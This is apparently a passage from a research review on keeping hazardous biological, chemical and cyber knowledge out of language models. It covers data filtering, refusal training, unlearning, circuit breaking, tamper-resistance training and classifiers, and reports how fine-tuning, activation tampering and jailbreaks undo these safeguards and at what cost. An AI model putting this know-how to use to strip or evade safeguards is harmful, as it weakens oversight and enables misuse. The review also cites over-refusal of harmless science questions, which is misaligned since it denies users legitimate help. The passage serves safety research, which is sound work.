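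The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that matched it on general tests of science and mathematics but whose biology data had not shrunk in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not affect the scores, and found that gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that halving the biology data had no substantial effect and that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

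This is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds. The two models differed in more than their biology data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that data. More importantly, it tested halving whole datasets, and half of a large biology collection still covers most of the subject because textbooks and papers repeat one another. A filter that missed half of the dangerous documents would probably not work well either, and Rathi and Radford found that even modest error rates make a filter much less effective. The comparison does not show what effect the weapons filter had, and Wallace and colleagues themselves note that putting the filtered documents back might make gpt-oss more dangerous.

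The result suggests that merely reducing the amount of biology in the training data, without finding and removing the specific material, would not noticeably reduce what the model knows.

### How the effect changes with model size

A filter that works on a small model might fail on a large one, because large models learn more from each document. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, in the proportion that makes the best use of a given amount of computing power.

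Filtered models predicted medical articles less well, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers therefore converted it into an effective compute slowdown, which they calculated as follows:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes. Plot each model's medical loss against the computing power used to train it, with both on logarithmic scales, and join the points with straight lines.
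2. Train a filtered model using an amount of computing power *C*, and measure its medical loss.
3. Find the point on the plot where an unfiltered model has the same medical loss, and read off the computing power it needed, *C*₀.
4. Divide the first amount by the second: *S* = *C*/*C*₀.

In models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of around 30, meaning that the filtered model was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, gave a slowdown of more than 7,000.

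These ratios can be converted to model sizes. When developers balance model size and data in this way, the computing power needed for training rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model is as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating beyond the measured points and is less certain than the figure of 30.

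Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model has a seven-thousandth of the medical knowledge. Suppose loss follows the power law *L* = *AC*^(−*b*), where *C* is computing power, *A* and *b* are constants, and *b* is 0.05. A slowdown of 7,000 then corresponds to a medical loss 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss 19% higher. The exponent is only an illustration, but with any small exponent, a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of computing power.

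The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering, because medical loss fell more slowly in the filtered models as they grew. If the filtered models follow *L* = *A*′*C*^(−*b*′), with a smaller exponent *b*′, then setting the two losses equal gives

*S* = (*A*′/*A*)^(1/*b*) × *C*^(1 − *b*′/*b*).

Since *b*′ is smaller than *b*, the exponent of *C* is positive and the slowdown *S* rises with computing power. Filtered models therefore fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size as both grow. But they still improve at medicine as long as *b*′ is above zero, so a large filtered model may know more medicine than a small one. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through a procedure, needs to know how capable the filtered model is as well as how far it trails the unfiltered one.

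Loss is also a slightly unfair measure, because loss masking directly changes the loss on medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions and tested them on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA, which comes from the United States medical licensing exam. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on both. Token filtering lowered scores on MedQA and the medical parts of MMLU more than document filtering did. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

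The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. After token filtering, the answers scored about ten times lower for correctness and three to four times lower for relevance and coherence. Document filtering lowered the scores less, and answers to general requests were not much worse under either method. The wrong answers were often confident. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A filtered model may therefore mislead people who ask innocent questions about the missing subject, unless the developer also trains it to decline those questions.

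### Can a model rebuild the missing knowledge?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a user cannot reactivate a capability a model never learned. A common objection to filtering is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. People first discovered the dangerous facts by building on general science, most of which a filter leaves in the training data. As models get better at reasoning, they should be able to repeat more of those discoveries. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would be of little use to scientists.

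The objection is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. One WMDP question asks what general attributes a biological weapon would need, and a well-informed reader could reason most of the way to an answer. Another asks which viral carrier can deliver genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Researchers learned that from experiments, and a model that has never read the results can narrow down the possibilities but cannot confirm the answer by reasoning alone. Many laboratory procedures depend on such results, such as which temperature or strain happened to work. A model with access to a laboratory, or a user willing to try several suggestions, could fill some of these gaps, but doing so would take time and failed attempts.

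Rathi and Radford's scaling results are the closest thing to a test of whether larger models rebuild medicine from biology and chemistry. If they did, the filtered models should have caught up with the unfiltered ones as they grew, but they fell further behind. However, models of up to 1.8 billion parameters are poor at reasoning, and predicting medical articles depends more on familiarity with medical writing than on deduction. The trend is therefore weak evidence about a model that can spend hours working through a scientific problem.

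Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the benefit of filtering could grow with model size only up to a point and then shrink. Very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful that they find with a search tool. A better filter would miss fewer examples, but even a perfect one would not stop a model from deducing dangerous knowledge from general science.

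They also argue that filtering would still be useful in that case. A model that has to work out a dangerous answer must reason about it at length, and reasoning models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitoring program would therefore have much more text in which to spot the danger than if the model had recalled the answer. This argument is good when applied to closed models but does not help with open-weight ones, because whoever runs an open-weight model can switch the monitor off.

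Evidence from strong reasoning models is thin. The gpt-oss result fits the objection, since gpt-oss is a reasoning model and did as well at biology as expected on half the data. But it fits a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the remaining half contained enough to learn from. Developers have since filtered the training data of stronger models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a proper test needs an unfiltered version of the same model, questions whose answers the filter had removed, and no search tool for either model. If the filtered model came close to the unfiltered one when allowed to reason for a long time, but not when it had to answer at once, it would be rebuilding the knowledge.

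The 2026 reviews of the field treat the matter as open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether innocuous data can teach dangerous abilities, and whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, says researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, but it describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available. Both statements can be true, because the evidence for durability comes mostly from attempts to retrain small models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* extends that work to models that read protein sequences.

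### Exam questions and practical skill

The objection is hard to settle partly because most filtering experiments test recall. O'Brien and colleagues point out that causing harm may also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps, which the WMDP questions do not measure.

Another problem with the medical tests is that their questions may appear on the web. A filter would remove those copies along with the rest of the medical text, so scores would fall partly because the model had not memorised the exam. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested for memorisation by showing models only the answer options from three medical tests, including both exams that Rathi and Radford used, and asking them to reconstruct the missing question. Models reconstructed up to a quarter of the questions. They may have remembered these questions or guessed them from unusual answer options.

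Even if every match came from memory, memorisation could explain only a minority of the correct answers. Each model reconstructed and correctly answered between 6.9% and 25.2% of the questions, and correctly answered another 55.9% to 71.0% that it could not reconstruct. These models were larger and more capable than Rathi and Radford's, so the proportions may not apply to theirs, but the results suggest that the medical exams mostly measure knowledge.

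OpenAI used tests closer to practical work. For one, Wallace and colleagues asked biologists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had carried out themselves that were not available online. The biologists then introduced errors and described what would go wrong. In the final test, which covered 52 procedures, the model had to find the cause. Such questions depend on experience that people rarely write down, so a filter might have little effect on a model's answers, or it might remove background the model needs to reason about the questions.

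These studies do not settle whether filtering leaves a model ignorant. Wallace and colleagues had a model that could attempt the practical tests, but no matching unfiltered model to compare it with. O'Brien and colleagues had matched filtered and unfiltered models, but these had received no post-training and could not follow instructions, let alone diagnose a failed experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model's behaviour in ways that their general benchmarks do not detect.

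Results from biology and medicine may also carry over poorly to computer security, where dangerous and useful skills are harder to separate. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training on hacking challenges and looked at why it still failed. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, misusing tools or managing time badly, and few came from gaps in its knowledge of security. If general skill limits how well a model can hack, removing text about hacking may achieve less than removing text about pathogens, and the model may become more dangerous just by becoming a better programmer.

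## How are models that hold hazardous knowledge kept from using it?

Once a model has learned dangerous knowledge, the developer can change its parameters so that it declines to use the knowledge or can no longer access it. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and run a second program that blocks dangerous questions and answers.

### Refusal training

Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then fine-tune the model to imitate these responses. Many also use preference optimisation, which needs two responses to each request, one preferred and one rejected. A popular version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

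*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]).

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. *π* is the model's probability of giving a response, *π*₀ is that probability before this training, *β* is a constant, and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a harmful request, *y*⁺ is a refusal and *y*⁻ is a harmful answer. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The formula doesn't require the model to lose the knowledge behind the harmful answer.

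Training can change a model's behavior while barely changing its parameters. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), researchers used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and compared its parameters with the originals. Every parameter vector, including those that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction). Many tiny shifts together kept the model from using the toxic vectors. GPT-2 is a small model, and toxicity is a propensity rather than knowledge, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites similar evidence that facts mostly stay where they were in the model after post-training. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) cites a study that found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer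 it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, measured how often refusal training fails. They gave two open-weight models harmful requests, first plainly and then with nine kinds of attack, some of which require access to the model's internals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of the plain requests and averaged 38.1% across all ten conditions. The corresponding figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct were 57.8% and 76.7%. Both models are old and small by current standards, but the gap between them shows how much a model's resistance depends on the quality of its training.

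Refusal training also blocks some harmless uses, because whether the model answers or declines depends on the user's apparent intent. A question about how a toxin works might come from a student or from someone planning to poison a person. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. It penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly, such as by suggesting something safer. The model can then explain a toxin in general terms and leave out details someone could act on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on dual-use questions and more helpful than o3, which had conventional refusal training. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments gave similar results.

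### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make the knowledge unusable even when the model agrees to answer. It needs a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of text the model should still handle well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set. Barez, Fu and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that this also tends to damage unrelated abilities and can make the whole model collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a more stable version, which treats the hazardous text as the rejected response in DPO and leaves out the preferred response.

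Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside the WMDP questions, changes activations instead. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and RMU scrambles the activations at one of them when the text is hazardous. Its loss has two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain set

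total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

In these formulas, *h*(*x*) stands for the activations that text *x* produces at the chosen layer, and *h*₀(*x*) for those in an unchanged copy of the model. The vector *u* points in a fixed random direction, *c* is a large number, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Training changes parameters only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Afterwards, when the model reads hazardous text, its later layers receive something close to noise, so it answers wrongly or produces gibberish. Other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

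In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, or from about 61% to 8% after correcting for guessing. Its score on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%.

That comparison leaves out the subjects the model is most likely to lose knowledge of. Li and colleagues examined these using CUT, an early version of the method that pushes activations in the direction from "expert" to "novice" instead of towards a random vector. CUT also produced the Zephyr-7B results given earlier. It lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points and largely preserved college biology and computer science, but it removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

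The choice of retain set helps explain the damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security text to use as the retain set, but unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set could teach the model the hazardous material again. The retain loss therefore did little to protect knowledge of harmless virology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method with lower average WMDP scores and higher MMLU scores than RMU, though it also uses Wikipedia text as its retain set.

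### Hidden or erased?

A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but can no longer express it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If a model has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded, its parameters should not depend on whether the true answer is 1948 or 1949. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *U*(*θ*) is the parameters after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

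Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, trained it again on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If the untaught facts came back, the model must still have contained them. The researchers calculated

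recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU, for gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and for training on wrong answers. Guessing explains only part of this figure. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all these facts would score 25% by guessing at random, which is a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38%.

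Deeb and Roger also checked whether retraining could teach the missing answers. They invented a set of random birthdays that a model had never seen, then trained it on four fifths of them. The model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, close to chance. The real facts may overlap more than invented birthdays do, although the researchers removed WMDP questions that shared information.

One exception came when the researchers taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Testing unlearning on invented facts that were just taught to a model could therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

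Li and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about CUT. They trained linear probes to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But methods like CUT work by scrambling activations, so a probe could fail even if the earlier parameters still held the facts. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise the model adds when it detects a hazardous context.

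Other experiments also suggest that the knowledge remains. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers made models unlearn Korean or some kinds of arithmetic, then trained new models with random starting parameters to imitate them. The new models behaved the same way but relearned the missing subject much more slowly than the originals did, so the originals must have kept something in their parameters that their outputs did not pass on. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed by rounding each parameter to 4 bits. Rounding cannot add knowledge of biology, so that knowledge must have survived the unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning mainly suppressed the usual phrasing of an answer and left the key fact largely intact.

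Training may hide knowledge rather than delete it because hiding it is enough to satisfy the training objective. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden not Deleted*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to trace completely. They trained each network to stop reporting one feature of its input while still reporting the others. Suppression brought the average score for detecting that feature down to 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and restoring a single number in the output layer raised it to 0.815. In this experiment, the researchers had fixed the part of the network that encodes its input, which guaranteed that the information survived. When they let that part change too, restoring the number no longer helped, though more flexible detectors still found traces of the feature. How thoroughly a network forgets therefore depends partly on which parameters the training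 can change.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as behaviour suppression and treats true forgetting as an open challenge. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

### Why hazardous and harmless knowledge are hard to separate

Networks use many of the same parameters and activations for related subjects, which makes it harder to remove knowledge of one subject completely. Samanta and colleagues work out a simple case in which one direction in the activations represents a harmless idea, another represents a hazardous one, and the cosine of the angle between them is *ρ*. Deleting the hazardous direction leaves 1 − *ρ*² of the harmless signal's strength, measured as squared length. This is 75% when *ρ* is 0.5 but only 19% when *ρ* is 0.9.

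A more careful edit can remove the hazardous direction and fully preserve the harmless one, but it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), which also amplifies any errors in them. The factor is 2.3 when *ρ* is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can separate them. Real models are not linear and spread an idea over many directions, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

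Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the idea on language models. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, but varied how strongly the training pushed biology into its own small set of parameters. They applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the damage was about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the models that kept biology most separate. With the third method it was only 1.3 times as large, and the error ranges overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that changing the training may have altered more than the entanglement, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. The damage was greater in subjects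 close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than in distant ones.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this damage "concept bleeding". Its method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model to map the directions they use most, so that unlearning can avoid those directions. That may protect harmless facts, but Barez and colleagues point out that a model can build a dangerous capability out of harmless facts, leaving no separate hazardous fact to remove. Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may miss them in new code.

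### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking leaves hazardous knowledge in the model but is designed to interrupt the model as it begins to use that knowledge. Zou and colleagues developed it from RMU, but they target the activations behind harmful answers in general instead of those for one subject. They train with a circuit-breaker set of harmful answers and a retain set of ordinary conversations, refusals, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. They often delete the request paired with a harmful answer because the model might otherwise start to refuse and not produce the activations they want to change.

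Their method, representation rerouting, has one loss for each set:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)))

retain loss = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖

The rerouting loss reaches zero when the activations for a harmful answer are at right angles to the original ones. The model can then no longer continue the answer coherently. As in RMU, the retain loss keeps other activations close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two are equal. Zou and colleagues also tried rerouting activations towards a random target, as RMU does, but training did not converge.

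Across the same ten conditions, circuit breaking reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral. The researchers had not trained the models against any of these attacks. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the circuit-breaker set, and the tests covered only single requests, not long conversations.

General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. But the share of requests it wrongly refused in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, an increase the ability tests did not show.

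### Training against simulated tampering

Retraining can undo refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking alike. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prevent this by including the attack in the training itself. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), works as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
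3. Measure how well the attack worked, and adjust the parameters from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Adjust them as well to keep predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.
5. Repeat from step 2 with different simulated attacks, 750 times in the main experiments.

Formally, TAR looks for parameters *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × average of *L*₁(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*₂(*θ*),

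where *L*₁ measures the attacker's success, *L*₂ measures the damage to harmless abilities, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance. Calculating exactly how each parameter affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation. TAR therefore works out which change would help the attacked model and applies it to the model from before the attack.

The choice of *L*₁ mattered a great deal. When the researchers maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss very large for the first few steps, after which the attack succeeded anyway. They had more success rewarding the attacked model for uncertainty, meaning that it spread its predictions over many possible next tokens. This eventually hindered the attacker at every step of the simulation.

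The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages. The third column is an average over up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column leaves out subjects related to the hazardous one.

| Hazardous subject and safeguard | WMDP score | WMDP score after attacks | MMLU, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Biology, RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
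| Biology, TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry, none | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| Chemistry, RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry, TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |
| Computer security, none | 46.4 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| Computer security, RMU | 29.5 | 42.2 | 66.8 |
| Computer security, TAR | 23.6 | 28.6 | 60.7 |

TAR kept the scores low after most attacks, but it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 10.6 points, compared with about 1 point for RMU. In the biology experiment, the model lost 30% of its advantage over guessing in subjects unrelated to biology. Few developers would accept such a loss in a general assistant. TAR was also less reliable against retraining that differed from the kinds it simulated.

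TAR was less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After retraining, a refusal-trained model complied with 72.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 63.9% for a model with TAR. TAR also reduced the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Classifiers that run alongside the model

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes protecting a closed model with two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. The "constitution" is a written description of which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers, so Anthropic can cover a new threat by editing the description and generating new examples.

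The first version of Constitutional Classifiers evaluated answers without the questions, and an answer can look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that evaluates both together. This made serious breaches rarer but required 50% more computation, so they divided the work between two stages.

In the first stage, a linear probe reads the activations that the model already produces as it writes, which takes very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often spot high-stakes conversations earlier than classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's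 scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer.

If the average is too high, the conversation goes to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

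Anthropic also paid people to attack each design. They tried to find a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a breach as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computation (first row = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
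|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because serious breaches are so rare. If the final system were no safer than the two-stage one without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious breaches on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 48%. If it had the same breach rate as the separate classifiers, that chance would still be about 12%. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Experts outside the paid programme found such methods for the two-stage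 version without a probe, with considerable effort.

The improvement in refusals also depends on which system is used as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers. But their own version of that older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

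A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those requests presumably deserved to be refused. But scientists such as biologists might run into the safeguard much more often than the average user, because the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

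## What brings filtered or suppressed knowledge back?

People who download an open-weight model can try to restore knowledge that its developer filtered out or suppressed. They can fine-tune the model on text about the missing subject, or leave its parameters unchanged and supply the information in the prompt, by hand or through a search tool.

### Measuring tamper resistance

To measure tamper resistance, researchers fine-tune a safeguarded model on text from the forget domain and test it at intervals until it does as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Glarou and Jaggi define recovery by the loss, which gives

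*T* = the smallest *t* for which *L*(*θ*ₜ) ≤ *L*(*φ*).

Here *θ*ₜ stands for the safeguarded model's parameters after fine-tuning on *t* tokens, *φ* for the unfiltered model's parameters, and *L* for the loss on unseen text from the forget domain. Other researchers count training steps, computation or dollars instead of tokens.

An attack with badly chosen training settings slows recovery and makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, therefore searched for the settings that restored each model fastest. Even then, a test can show only that a safeguard withstood the attacks the researchers tried.

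### Retraining language models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them on the biology papers they had used to build the filter. They ran four attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. The attacks raised the filtered models' scores, but they still ended well below the unfiltered model's. Many earlier safeguards, all added after pretraining, had lasted a few dozen steps at most. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing safeguards failed after "only a handful of fine-tuning steps". Their own method, TAR, seemed to be an exception. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it takes so much computation and because, in two later studies they cite, it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

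An earlier benchmark had ranked circuit breaking as the most tamper-resistant method. It differed most clearly from filtering when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly recovered their biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General articles could hardly have taught the models specialist virology, so circuit breaking must have left that knowledge in place. A company that fine-tunes a model protected by circuit breaking on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

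Filtering did less well against tampering that altered the models' activations directly. After this attack, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but did not improve in the same way on the cloze test. The researchers therefore suspect that the attacked models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. They fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters on medical articles until each matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. Token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar comparison on models with about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how many tokens each safeguard took to undo, with document filtering set to 1.

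| Safeguard | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Loss masking | 2 | not tested |
| Token removal | 8.7 | 2.2 |

RMU outperformed document filtering in the second study partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained on filtered text, so that model had both safeguards. Of the safeguards in the table, token removal was the hardest to undo in both studies, but its advantage varied greatly. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold gap between document filtering and post-training methods, which neither study found.

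The absolute numbers differ even more. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to match the unfiltered one, roughly the length of 16 scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Deep Ignorance* had still not caught up after 3,000 times as many tokens. The models and subjects were different, but the main reason is probably the choice of test. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical articles, which falls as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical writing, and that takes little text. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about particular facts, which the model has to learn before it can answer. Its figures are therefore the better guide to how much training it takes to restore specific knowledge, though even the unfiltered model often got the questions wrong.

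A low score before an attack is also weak evidence of tamper resistance. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model began with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, so it seemed to know less. But its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' loss fell more gradually.

Whichever safeguard they had, larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens, as a share of their pretraining data, to regain filtered or suppressed knowledge. The share fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method, so filtering's advantage over unlearning should widen as models grow. The absolute number of tokens may not fall, because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text.

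A retest of the same models also raises a more basic doubt about the *Deep Ignorance* result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the filtered model's advantage can vanish or even reverse, so slow recovery in one test doesn't guarantee slow recovery in another. They accept that filtering can still be useful.

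### What an attack costs

Running ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) puts the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack takes nearly 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour.

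This price covers only the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level. Full recovery would cost more, but ten times as much computation would still cost only about $500. Pretraining the model took roughly 2,000 times as much computation as the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues had already written that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected good data to be harder to obtain than the equipment or skill. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they suggested that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a research proxy. But they acknowledged that nobody understands how the effort spent on a dataset affects an attack's success,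 and a rough collection might work nearly as well as a careful one.

The estimate from Maiwald and colleagues leaves out the cost of data. It also assumes that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model, which some would-be attackers do not.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

In biology, much of the data is already public. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, and it can generate new sequences or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes to keep the open model from helping people design viruses dangerous to humans. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without sequences unique to viruses or sequences from an official United States list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its developers also stopped it from following prompts about viruses and toxins.

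A 2026 journal commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, notes that filtering made Evo 2 worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere.

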